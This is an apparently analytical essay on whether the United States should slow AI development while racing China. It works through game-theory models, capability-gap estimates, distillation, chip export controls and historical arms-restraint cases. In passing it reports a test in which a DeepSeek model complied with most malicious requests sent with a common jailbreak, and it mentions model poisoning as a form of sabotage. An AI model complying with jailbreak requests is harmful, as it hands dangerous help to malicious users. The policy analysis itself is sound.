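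| A lead of a few months is usable in war | A country disables a well-defended military network with a model its rival lacks, and the network stays down for weeks | Defenders with older models repair the damage within hours |
| Superintelligence is decisive | A navy's AI can track nearly all of its own submarines for months, although their crews are trying to hide | New decoys or tactics soon hide them again |

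The claim about a short lead is the easiest to test. The Pentagon could run the same war game many times with equal forces, giving one side the newest model and the other a model from six months earlier. It could then give both sides the same model, but let one side practise with it for six months first. If practice made more difference than the newer model, American officials would have more reason to worry about slow military procurement than about a slowdown in training new models.

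## What the logic of racing says about stepping back alone

A government deciding whether to race needs to know how bad it would be to come second and how likely racing is to end in disaster for everyone. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows how the two answers combine. People who think neither side can stop usually treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes this reading. Two officials who agree about everything except how dangerous racing is can disagree about whether it is a prisoner's dilemma.

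### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are invented. Two countries each choose whether to race or hold back. Each values dominance at 10, parity at 6, subordination at 2 and a catastrophe, which would hit both, at 0.

- If both hold back, they are safe and end at parity.
- If only one races, it causes a catastrophe with probability q1. Otherwise it dominates the other.
- If both race, the probability of catastrophe is q2. Otherwise they end at parity.

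A country's expected score is the value of the outcome times the chance of avoiding catastrophe. If q1, the chance of catastrophe when only one country races, is 0.1, that country scores 10 × 0.9 = 9 and its rival scores 2 × 0.9 = 1.8.

| q1 and q2 | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 6 | 9 | 1.8 | 4.8 | Race, whatever the rival does |
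| 0.5 and 0.7 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1.8 | Do what the rival does |
| 0.5 and 0.9 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0.6 | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma. A country scores 3 points more by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and score 4.8 instead of the 6 they would score if neither raced.

The second row is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. Katzke and Futerman mean this kind of game when they call the race a trust dilemma. In this game, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 44 percent likely to do the same.

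In the third row, a country should hold back even if it is sure its rival will race. It would score only 1 by holding back, but it would score even less, 0.6, by racing.

Two conditions separate these cases. A country should match its rival's restraint if 6 > 10(1 − q1), or q1 > 0.4. It should hold back against a racing rival if 2(1 − q1) > 6(1 − q2). The second condition is much harder to meet, because the chance of avoiding catastrophe with two racers must be less than a third of the chance with one. If q1 is 0.5, for example, q2 must be above about 0.83.

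If only the second condition holds, as when q1 is 0.1 and q2 is 0.8, the game is chicken. Each country wants to race if the other holds back and to hold back if the other races, so each tries to convince the other that it will never stop.

### The danger that a second racer adds

If China is going to race whatever the United States does, American restraint removes only the extra danger that a second racer would add. If a second racer adds none, so that q1 and q2 are equal, racing is three times as good for the United States as holding back, even if the chance of catastrophe is 99 percent.

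*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) builds its model around this point. Because the catastrophe hits both sides, it cancels out when each side compares its options, and both keep racing however large the harm would be. The reasoning is sound if a second racer adds no danger, but that is hard to believe in general. A laboratory with a rival close behind has less time for testing than one without, and two projects have twice as many chances to lose control of a system.

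*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also arrives at a prisoner's dilemma, but does so by assuming that states care more about their relative capability than about absolute safety, because domination by a rival is an immediate threat and misaligned AI is a future one. Under that assumption, a country that pauses alone becomes less secure by definition. Some officials do think this way, but the model cannot show that they are right, because it assumes their view from the start.

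The values matter as much as the probabilities. If coming second is an ordinary disadvantage, worth 4 instead of 2, then holding back alone in the second row of the table scores 2, which beats the 1.8 from joining the race. But if subordination is as bad as catastrophe, no country should ever hold back while its rival races. Which game the two countries are playing therefore depends partly on whether a lead in AI would decide a war.

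The example also makes catastrophe only slightly worse than subordination. Someone who thinks a catastrophe would mean human extinction might value it at −50, and should then match a rival's restraint once q1 is above about 7 percent. If q1 were 15 percent, they should hold back even against a racing rival, provided that joining the race would raise the risk of catastrophe above 21 percent. People can therefore favour unilateral restraint without thinking that catastrophe is likely.

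### "Racing to the Precipice"

In practice a country can race more or less carefully. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this choice. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability *s*, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

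A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting an equally careful rival win, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

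*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If *μ* is at least *en*, they take complete precautions. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*). A large *μ* lowers the risk because skill then decides the race and carelessness gains a team little.

With *μ* = 2 and maximum enmity, two teams take complete precautions. Adding a third team raises the chance of disaster to 33 percent, and having five raises it to 60 percent. Halving the enmity among the five cuts it to 20 percent.

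The race is usually more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. For two teams with the same *μ* and maximum enmity, the chance of disaster is zero if neither knows either team's capability, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if both know both. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that knows its rival is close behind.

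There are exceptions. If enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams reduces the danger, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that gambled.

When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, which is close to a formula for Amodei's proposal. At maximum enmity, the leader can give up exactly its lead for safety, which is the limit Amodei sets. If enmity is 0.5, it can give up twice its lead. The follower could still overtake it, but only by taking so many risks that it would be better off letting the leader win.

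The follower's enmity is the one that matters here. The United States could slow down by more than its lead without provoking China to cut corners if Beijing thought it could live with an American success, but not if Beijing expected to lose its independence. At least in this model, American talk of dominance therefore reduces the time that American companies can safely spend on safety work. Real leads are measured in months, and nobody can convert months into the model's units of safety, so the formula gives no number for an actual slowdown.

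### Later models

Robert Trager, a political scientist at Oxford, and his co-authors have changed two of these assumptions. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modelled a race to use a risky technology in which players learn more by waiting, which gives them a reason to be patient. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) studied how rivals' uncertainty about each other's capabilities can help or harm safety. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) cites the 2024 paper as evidence that changing what rivals know can promote cooperation.

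Their own model, published by the research organisation RAND, has two equal countries. Building AGI first is worth *A* and coming second is worth *B*. A cautious country has a chance *x*, below one half, of beating a hurried rival, and hurrying by either country costs both of them *c*. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when:

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

If *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is a quarter, the left side is 2. A shared cost below 2 gives a prisoner's dilemma, and a higher one gives a stag hunt. Stepping back alone is never worthwhile, however high the cost, because *c* is the same whether one country hurries or both do and therefore cancels out. Abraham and colleagues say the game would change if two hurried countries were more dangerous than one. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND study, added risks that accumulate over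 time to a series of US–China games and concluded that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

In one recent model, a leader does have reason to pause alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a country that races to superintelligence and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of it, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. In the model, a country that pauses is safe if it wins, but less likely to win.

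Suppose losing the race is worth nothing and the leader would win 90 percent of the time if both raced. At the paper's lower level of technological uncertainty, pausing cuts the leader's chance of winning to 67 percent but also cuts the overall chance of catastrophe from 15 to 5 percent. The leader should pause alone if losing control would be about as bad as winning is good. If the two countries are level, pausing cuts a country's chance of winning from 50 to 18 percent and barely reduces the chance of catastrophe, so losing control would have to be about nine times as bad as winning is good to justify pausing.

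Roussel and colleagues call the situation in which the leader pauses and the follower races "Subversion". With the same numbers, this situation holds until the harm of losing control is nearly four times the benefit of winning. Above that ratio, the follower also prefers to pause.

The "pause" in this model is closer to Amodei's pacing than to a full stop, since a country that stops work completely cannot win two races out of three. Two of the paper's authors also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and the paper has not yet been peer-reviewed. But anyone can check the formulas in the appendix, and they support the fairly modest claim that a country with a comfortable lead can gain by being careful even if its rival is not.

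Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar result for companies that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading company's capability gets ahead of it, both companies face a risk of disaster, which grows with the distance and would end their profits. Their result has three ranges:

- At low risk, they race.
- At intermediate risk, they may race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects of the other.
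- At high risk, racing all the time stops being an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

The danger in this model depends only on the leading company, so slowing down makes everyone safer only if the leader does it, and only until its rival catches up. In one example, with a risk just below the high range, a leader slows down, lets its rival catch up and then races again. It ends up only 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced throughout. Faster progress in safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because a company then gains less growth by racing instead.

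Fudenberg and Koh disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about secrecy. A company that can hide a new model before release can build a lead before its rival responds, so the longer companies can hide models, the harder pacing is to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh think placing outside evaluators inside companies would help. The two papers differ because Armstrong's teams choose once, so they can use knowledge of a rival's strength only to decide when to gamble. When companies watch and respond to each other, each can make its restraint depend on the other's. The second situation seems closer to that of the United States and China, which have been reacting to each other's chips and models for years.

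*Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the same two economists, studies companies that can stop but never restart. When the risk is high, each company wants to stop if and only if the other does. If they cannot monitor each other well, they enter a war of attrition, in which each holds out in the hope that the other will quit first.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

All these models let a country race, slow down or stop, but none lets it attack the other's project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that countries would. Their name for the result is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. (Wang is the Scale AI founder behind the "AI War" advertisement.)

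Like Katzke and Futerman, they expect a country to disable a rival's project before it produces superintelligence. They add that the country would be in danger whether the rival kept control of the system or lost it. Since each side knows the other would disable its project, neither should try to build superintelligence. They expect that an American crash programme to build it would typically end in extreme escalation.

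*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could start with cyberattacks and the poisoning of models and escalate to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. It cites as precedents American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and Allied sabotage of Germany's in the Second World War. In those cases, though, the attackers were trying to stop a weaker or already hostile country, whereas China and the United States could each do enormous damage in retaliation.

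If MAIM worked, a country could stop racing without trusting its rival. In the first row of the table, a country whose rival races scores 1.8 if it holds back and 4.8 if it races too. Suppose it could hold back and sabotage the rival, restoring parity at a score of 6. Holding back would then be better than racing if the sabotage worked more than about 71 percent of the time. This calculation ignores retaliation, which could easily make sabotage not worth the risk.

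Sabotage probably would not work that reliably. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that each side needs to see what the other is doing and be able to stop it. But a training run that leads to superintelligence may look much like one that improves a chatbot. Neither country has said what it would attack, which makes the threat a weaker deterrent because the other side does not know what would trigger it.

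*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) raises a different problem. Cyberattacks and covert sabotage may stop working as laboratories improve their defences, leaving only the threat of missiles. Deterrence would then be much less stable, because a government would have to choose between starting a war and letting its rival finish.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei want better protection against theft, which would also make sabotage harder. This strengthens Katzke and Futerman's warning that guarding American research gives China more reason to attack.

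MAIM also depends on leaders being willing to risk a war over superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues doubted that they would be until a rival's AI was visibly improving itself. By then an attack might come too late. Even a small chance of attack could still deter cautious leaders from provoking anyone, since they could lose a data centre that cost tens of billions of dollars.

### What the models leave out

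Companies do most of the racing, but the models of states treat each country as one player. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed and disaster becomes more likely. Once the market in the model passes a critical size, companies race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off on average.

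A government can do something about this without its rival's help, because it can regulate its own companies. Suppose three American and two Chinese teams are racing. If Washington made the American teams act as one, the number of teams would fall from five to three. Under Armstrong's formula, with the values used earlier, the chance of disaster would then fall from 60 to 33 percent. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that consolidation can help in some conditions. But a merged project would concentrate power, one of Katzke and Futerman's three dangers. Binding safety rules for all American laboratories might achieve part of the benefit with less of that risk.

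Politicians also have goals of their own. Roussel and colleagues note that an American governing party faces a presidential election every four years, so it may make choices that are bad for the country in the long run. A president who slowed down AI would suffer politically at once as share prices fell, and voters would never see the disaster he had prevented. But in a Future of Life Institute poll, 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, so restraint might also win votes.

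Many of the models let each side choose only once, whereas real governments can change course. Abraham and colleagues therefore also modelled countries that choose again in every round until one of them builds AGI. Each country can be cautious but threaten to hurry in every later round if the other hurries once. If AGI is still far off, this threat can keep both cautious, provided that two cautious countries earn more from ordinary AI in the meantime than two hurried ones. The threat weakens as AGI gets closer, because there is less future cooperation to lose, so countries that want to use it should start early. Repeated choices also make a first step less risky, since a country can slow down slightly, see what its rival does and speed up again if necessary.

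The hardest problem is that leaders may disagree about the danger. Suppose Washington believes the second row of the table and Beijing believes the first. Washington would hold back if Beijing did, but it knows Beijing thinks racing is fairly safe and will race whatever Washington does. Washington therefore races too, although it expects a 70 percent chance of catastrophe. If Washington believed the third row, it would hold back even though Beijing would race.

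Washington could try to persuade Beijing that the danger is real, but a country that wants its rival to stop has a reason to exaggerate. Evidence from Chinese laboratories, or evidence they could reproduce with their own models, would probably persuade Beijing more than anything Anthropic or the White House published.

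## What would happen to the gap if one side slowed down?

Chinese laboratories get some of their speed from American ones. They copy American models, reuse methods that Americans have already tested, and train on American chips. If American laboratories slowed down, Chinese ones might slow down too, even if nobody in Beijing wanted them to. Most of the game-theory models leave out this effect, so in them the rival keeps its own speed when the leader slows down.

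### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score. For every day from 2023 to December 2025, it took the best Chinese model's score and counted back to the last day when the best American model had scored no higher. The gap averaged seven months. It reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, and has been as short as four.

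Government testers use fewer tests, but some are private, so developers cannot train on them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind on nine tests, two of them private. The UK AI Security Institute measured only hacking skills. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it reported that two Chinese models matched American ones released four to seven months earlier. The best open models had trailed by six to ten months through most of 2025.

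In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 seemed to contradict all these estimates. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* But The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reported that K3 was far behind in hard mathematics, and UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse at hacking than the latest American models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that it was six months behind overall, and at least four.

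By late November the Americans had pulled ahead again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that the best Chinese model scored 47 on a widely used index, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Part of that gap comes from tests that had just been added to the index.

The estimates differ partly because they compare different things. Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by only four months since January 2026, but that is not the gap between China and the United States. Almost all the estimates also use release dates, and American companies often wait months to release their best models. ChinaTalk therefore adds about two months to the American lead, making it roughly nine.

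Mowshowitz also thought that K3 was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, but that each month now brought more progress. A government that cares about what a rival can do should therefore track the gap in abilities as well as the number of months.

### Why the follower depends on the leader

ChinaTalk calls the follower's advantage "drafting", after cyclists who ride close behind a leader to escape the wind. The best-known form is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

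A laboratory that distills can skip many of the failed attempts involved in reinforcement learning and related methods, which now use more than half of American companies' compute. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after it learned from 800,000 examples written by the company's strongest model.

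Chinese companies seem to do this on a large scale. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Anthropic had traced over 16 million exchanges to more than 24,000 accounts used by three Chinese companies. By September, Anthropic had counted more than 180 million messages from five companies in five months, most of which it attributed to Alibaba. These are one company's accusations against its competitors, and Moonshot says K3's gains came from a new design.

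Drafting also includes much that is clearly not theft. A laboratory that waits a few months can buy the same training data and practice tasks for far less. It also knows which methods work, as rivals did after OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, although little public information was available. Drafting can also involve actual theft, by spies or by employees who take secrets with them.

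The best estimate of how much distillation helps Chinese laboratories comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. According to ChinaTalk's account of IFP's reasoning, the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which by past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that distillation closes about six and a half months of that gap. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* compares this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

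The figures are consistent if each doubling of compute is worth about three and a quarter months. Sixteen times the compute is four doublings, or 13 months, and four times is two doublings, or six and a half months. The growth rates that Scharre gives for compute and better algorithms imply a similar figure of about three and a half months per doubling. But Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a smaller, tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, so the conversion from compute to time is far from settled.

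The share that comes from distillation is even less certain, because IFP had little evidence. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft agrees that the gap could almost double without distillation, though he starts from a gap of three to six months. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that the copied data mostly gets a model started and that the model's own reinforcement learning produces the large gains. Beren, who works at the AI company Zyphra, thinks Chinese experts could write the same data at greater cost. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds that the benefits are uneven and are largest for laboratories that have not yet built their own training methods.

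If Beren is right, distillation saves China money more than time, and an American slowdown would hold China back less than IFP's figures suggest. But ChinaTalk thinks drafting as a whole saves China somewhat more than six and a half months, because it includes everything a follower learns by waiting. It estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind, instead of six to seven, if it could not follow the United States.

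### Two ways to slow down

In December 2026, ChinaTalk used these estimates to examine two ways the US could slow down. In the first, the government restricts what laboratories can use, such as compute or AI that automates AI research. In the second, laboratories keep building at full speed but test new models for longer before releasing them.

ChinaTalk expects restrictions on inputs to remove a good part of the US lead, but probably not all of it. One reason is that each further improvement takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last one. On IFP's scale, if American laboratories gave up half their compute, they would lose 3.25 months of their 13-month lead. They would still have eight times as much compute as the Chinese laboratories. To lose the whole lead, they would have to give up fifteen-sixteenths of their compute.

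That calculation assumes American compute keeps growing after the cut. A law that froze it at today's level would shrink the American lead much more, and the loss would grow every month as China added chips. The calculation also leaves out limits on automated research, whose effect depends on how much AI speeds up research.

Releasing American models later would probably not reduce the real US lead, according to ChinaTalk, and might increase it. If learning from released American models puts China about six months ahead of where it would otherwise be, and American companies hold each model back for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories lose about six months of new models to learn from. The lead could grow only so far, because China would be only 13 or 14 months behind even if it could not copy anything. Spies could also still steal an unreleased model.

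Delaying the release of American models would make the US lead look much smaller than it was. If Chinese companies kept to their schedule at first, a six-month delay would shrink the published gap from seven months to one, even though the unreleased American models were as far ahead as before. Politicians who read the rankings would think the policy had failed unless they could also see the laboratories' internal results.

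ChinaTalk argues that slowing down would shrink the American lead less than many people fear, which strengthens the case for American regulation without an agreement with China. It expects American companies to lose some revenue, though not necessarily to Chinese competitors. It also acknowledges that nobody knows what form a slowdown would take, that estimates of drafting (how much Chinese labs gain by following American ones) vary considerably, and that the result depends on when the slowdown happens.

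### An illustrative year at half speed

Suppose the United States leads by 7 months and then moves at half speed for a year, making 6 months' worth of normal progress. If China keeps going at full speed, the lead falls to 1 month (7 + 6 − 12). If China slows to 70 percent of its usual speed because the leader it follows has slowed, the lead falls only to 4.6 months (7 + 6 − 8.4).

| China's speed | American lead after a year |
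|---|---|
| 50% | 7 months |
| 70% | 4.6 months |
| 100% | 1 month |
| 150% | China leads by 5 months |

The answer depends most on how fast China progresses, which nobody has measured. IFP estimated how many months of progress China has gained so far by copying. To turn that into a speed, we have to guess how the gain would change as the gap closed.

Drafting may always halve the gap that China's own resources would leave. Without drafting, China would start the year 14 months behind and finish it 8 months behind (14 + 6 − 12). With drafting, it would start 7 months behind and finish 4 months behind, so it would have made 9 months of progress in 12, or 75 percent of full speed. But if drafting is always worth 7 months, China would finish 1 month behind, as if it had kept up full speed.

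The first assumption seems more realistic in the long run, because a follower that has almost caught up has little left to copy. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his staff from distilling other companies' models for a similar reason, arguing that copying Claude could close the gap but would make it hard to get ahead. In the first few months, though, Chinese laboratories could still learn from American models that were already public, so they might barely slow down.

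The difference between the two assumptions matters more in a long slowdown. If the United States stayed at half speed, it would lose a 7-month lead in 28 months under the first assumption and in 14 months under the second.

### What if the copying has already stopped?

American companies are trying to cut China off from their models. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for accounts that seem to be harvesting answers to train other models, a practice called distillation. Anthropic says its first results suggest a 90 to 99 percent fall in the data that distillers collect.

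It also expects people to find ways around this. ChinaTalk describes a grey market in China that resells access to Claude through foreign middlemen, and research that trained models on reasoning another model had reconstructed from short summaries. A coding model that hides its reasoning also still has to show the changes it makes to a program and the tests it runs. Coding is where China seems to have copied most and is closest to the United States.

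Stopping distillation would by itself extend the American lead towards 13 months, which would leave more time for safety work. But Chinese laboratories would then depend less on American ones, so they would slow down less if the Americans did. Advocates of a slowdown therefore cannot count on the full benefit of both a longer lead and a follower that slows down automatically.

### Chips

Compute limits how fast China can advance, whether or not it has others' work to copy. Anthropic's *2028*, a May 2026 policy paper, cites an outside analysis that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites a lower estimate from IFP, that Huawei would produce 1 to 2 percent as much as the United States in 2026. Google and Amazon also design chips, so comparing Huawei with Nvidia alone understates the US lead.

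China's share of existing compute is much larger than its share of new production because most of its compute comes from American chips. IFP estimates that China rents nearly a quarter of its compute from abroad and gets another fifth from smuggled chips, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

Other estimates differ widely. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total at the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s, including rented chips. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, thinks renting from American cloud companies could already add more than 60 percent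 to the compute China owns, while IFP's share implies that all foreign renting adds about a third.

The export controls have changed several times. Dutch and American rules have kept the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China since 2019, and the United States has barred sales of fast memory for AI chips since December 2024. In January 2026 Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200, which is less powerful than its best chips, but Beijing has in effect blocked the imports. Many H200s are reportedly in storage in Hong Kong, so Beijing could ease China's chip shortage by letting them in.

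Until November, Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad that they could not buy. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers. They brought their training data in suitcases full of hard drives because sending it over the internet might have taken months.

A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for many such rentals. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) says the rule covers overseas data centres that provide large amounts of advanced computing to companies headquartered in China. Some operators already doing this must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. The new rules also require licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to Fraza's *США обмежують доступ китайських компаній до обчислювальних потужностей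 для ШІ*.

Chinese companies may still be able to get around the new rule. Middlemen might rent chips in Japan or Kazakhstan, and Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to have large stockpiles. Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted in May that the Commerce Department had few powers over remote use of data centres inside the United States. Smuggling also continues, though governments can reduce it. After American pressure led Malaysia to require export permits for AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent.

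Anthropic thinks that closing these loopholes and stopping distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. In one of its two scenarios for 2028, the US has done both, and China does not match that year's American models until 2029 or 2030. In the other, the US has left the loopholes open or loosened its controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic has a commercial interest in weaker Chinese competitors, so its numbers need checking.

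IFP's figures support the lower half of Anthropic's range. If China lost all its rented and smuggled chips as well as drafting, the American advantage in compute would rise from 16-fold to about 29-fold, giving a lead of about 16 months. A 24-month lead would require a more than 150-fold advantage. Even 16 months is a generous estimate, because no rule can take back chips that smugglers have already delivered.

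### What could make China faster

A Chinese lab might discover a method that makes up for its lack of chips. DeepSeek has found important ways to get more out of each chip. ChinaTalk relies on an argument by Epoch's Anson Ho that labs with little compute are unlikely to find such methods faster than labs with a lot, which can run more experiments. This is a reasonable guess about the average, but a single lab could still make a lucky discovery. American labs could copy the discovery once it became public, but they would start later and might not be allowed to use it fully during a slowdown.

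China's lead in energy is less worrying. It generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and cheap power helps it run less efficient chips, but Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that power stations cannot replace missing chips and memory. Qian also doubts that researchers returning to China would make much difference during a slowdown, because 87 of 100 leading Chinese-born researchers at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025.

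The possibility that AI will speed up its own research is a much more serious objection. An American slowdown might restrict this kind of work while China might not. In the illustrative example, China overtakes the United States within the year if its speed rises above about 108 percent, and ends up five months ahead at 150 percent. China's automated researchers would not need to be as good as the best American ones to have that effect.

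Automated research also needs chips, to run the AI researchers and to test their ideas. This favours the Americans, but much less if their own rules limit that research. Such a limit therefore seems riskier for the leader than a longer wait before release. It may also do more for safety, because automated research is what Amodei fears most. The United States could reduce the risk to its lead by lifting the limit if it saw signs that China was speeding up.

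A hidden project would make those signs harder to see. There is no public evidence that China has one, and according to ChinaTalk, Chinese companies tend to rush out their best models rather than hide them. A secret project would also need a lot of chips, but Beijing could get them by combining what its companies already have. If six companies had equal shares, for example, the combined project would have six times as much compute as any one of them. On IFP's scale, that would be worth about eight months, which is more than the current gap.

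This would hurt Beijing badly, since Chinese companies would have few chips left to serve customers or develop their own models. Someone would probably notice the shortage. American officials would therefore have to watch Chinese cloud services and release schedules as well as test scores. Similar test scores every few months would reassure them only if Chinese companies were still releasing models and renting out chips as usual.

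### If China slowed down instead

A year at half speed would put China six months further behind, at 13 months instead of 7. But if learning from American models kept closing half of the gap, China would be only 10 months behind, half of the 20 months it would be behind on its own. American laboratories would hardly slow down, since they learn far less from Chinese models than Chinese laboratories learn from theirs, though they would miss some ideas for using chips efficiently.

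The new rule and the measures against distillation are slowing some Chinese companies, though nobody has seen China slow down by choice. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Zhipu has missed its November date for GLM-5.5, which might not appear until early 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its main models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign compute. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the gap could grow to nine months.

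Those delays are only a rough guide to what a voluntary slowdown would do. A company that loses its chips looks for others, and Moonshot is already trying to rent some in Europe. A company that slowed down on Beijing's orders would keep its chips and could speed up again whenever Beijing allowed it. It could also learn from the American models released in the meantime, unless the new barriers against distillation held. So China could probably recover from a year of restraint more easily than the United States, because a country that has lost the lead can copy new advances only if it stays close to its rival.

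Slowing down would mainly hurt the smaller Chinese companies. Zhipu, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax have no profitable business to support them and need new models to attract investors. If Beijing wanted them to slow down, it might have to pay them.

If China slowed down, other countries would gain time to protect themselves. AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as a period in which defenders can fix their systems, before anyone can download a model with the same hacking skills and remove its safeguards. Some of China's open models already have weak safeguards. In one CAISI test that Anthropic cites, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models. If Chinese companies released their next models three to six months later, hospitals and power companies would have that much longer to repair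 flaws the best American models had already found.

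## What one-sided steps and agreements between rivals have achieved

States have sometimes held back on a weapon before their rivals agreed to do the same. Five cases from the past 120 years give some idea of how rivals respond.

| Who held back | What it cost | What the rival did | Could the rival check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain ordered fewer battleships, 1906–08 | Part of its lead at sea | Germany built faster | Mostly |
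| The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain stopped nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Nearly three years of testing | The Soviet Union resumed almost without warning | Large tests only |
| The United States gave up biological weapons, 1969 | Very little | The Soviet Union signed a ban and secretly broke it | No |
| The United States withdrew most short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | Very little | The Soviet Union promised much the same | Partly |
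| The United States ended destructive anti-satellite missile tests, 2022 | Very little | Russia and China made no pledge | Yes |

### Battleships

In 1905 Britain planned to order four large warships a year. The Liberals, who took office that December, wanted the money for social reform and hoped other countries would agree to limits at the Hague peace conference of 1907. They ordered three ships in 1906, three in 1907 and two in 1908, for a total of eight instead of the planned twelve.

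Germany refused to discuss arms limits at the conference. In 1908 it changed its naval law to start four large ships a year instead of three, and that year it started twice as many as Britain. The British public was alarmed, and in 1909 the government ordered eight ships at once. Britain lost part of its lead for a few years, but it could afford to win it back.

British restraint probably didn't cause the German build-up. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German navy office, had wanted since the 1890s to build a fleet so strong that Britain would not risk fighting it, and the British cuts only brought that goal closer. A general limit would have kept Germany in second place, and Beijing objects to an equal slowdown in AI because it would do the same to China.

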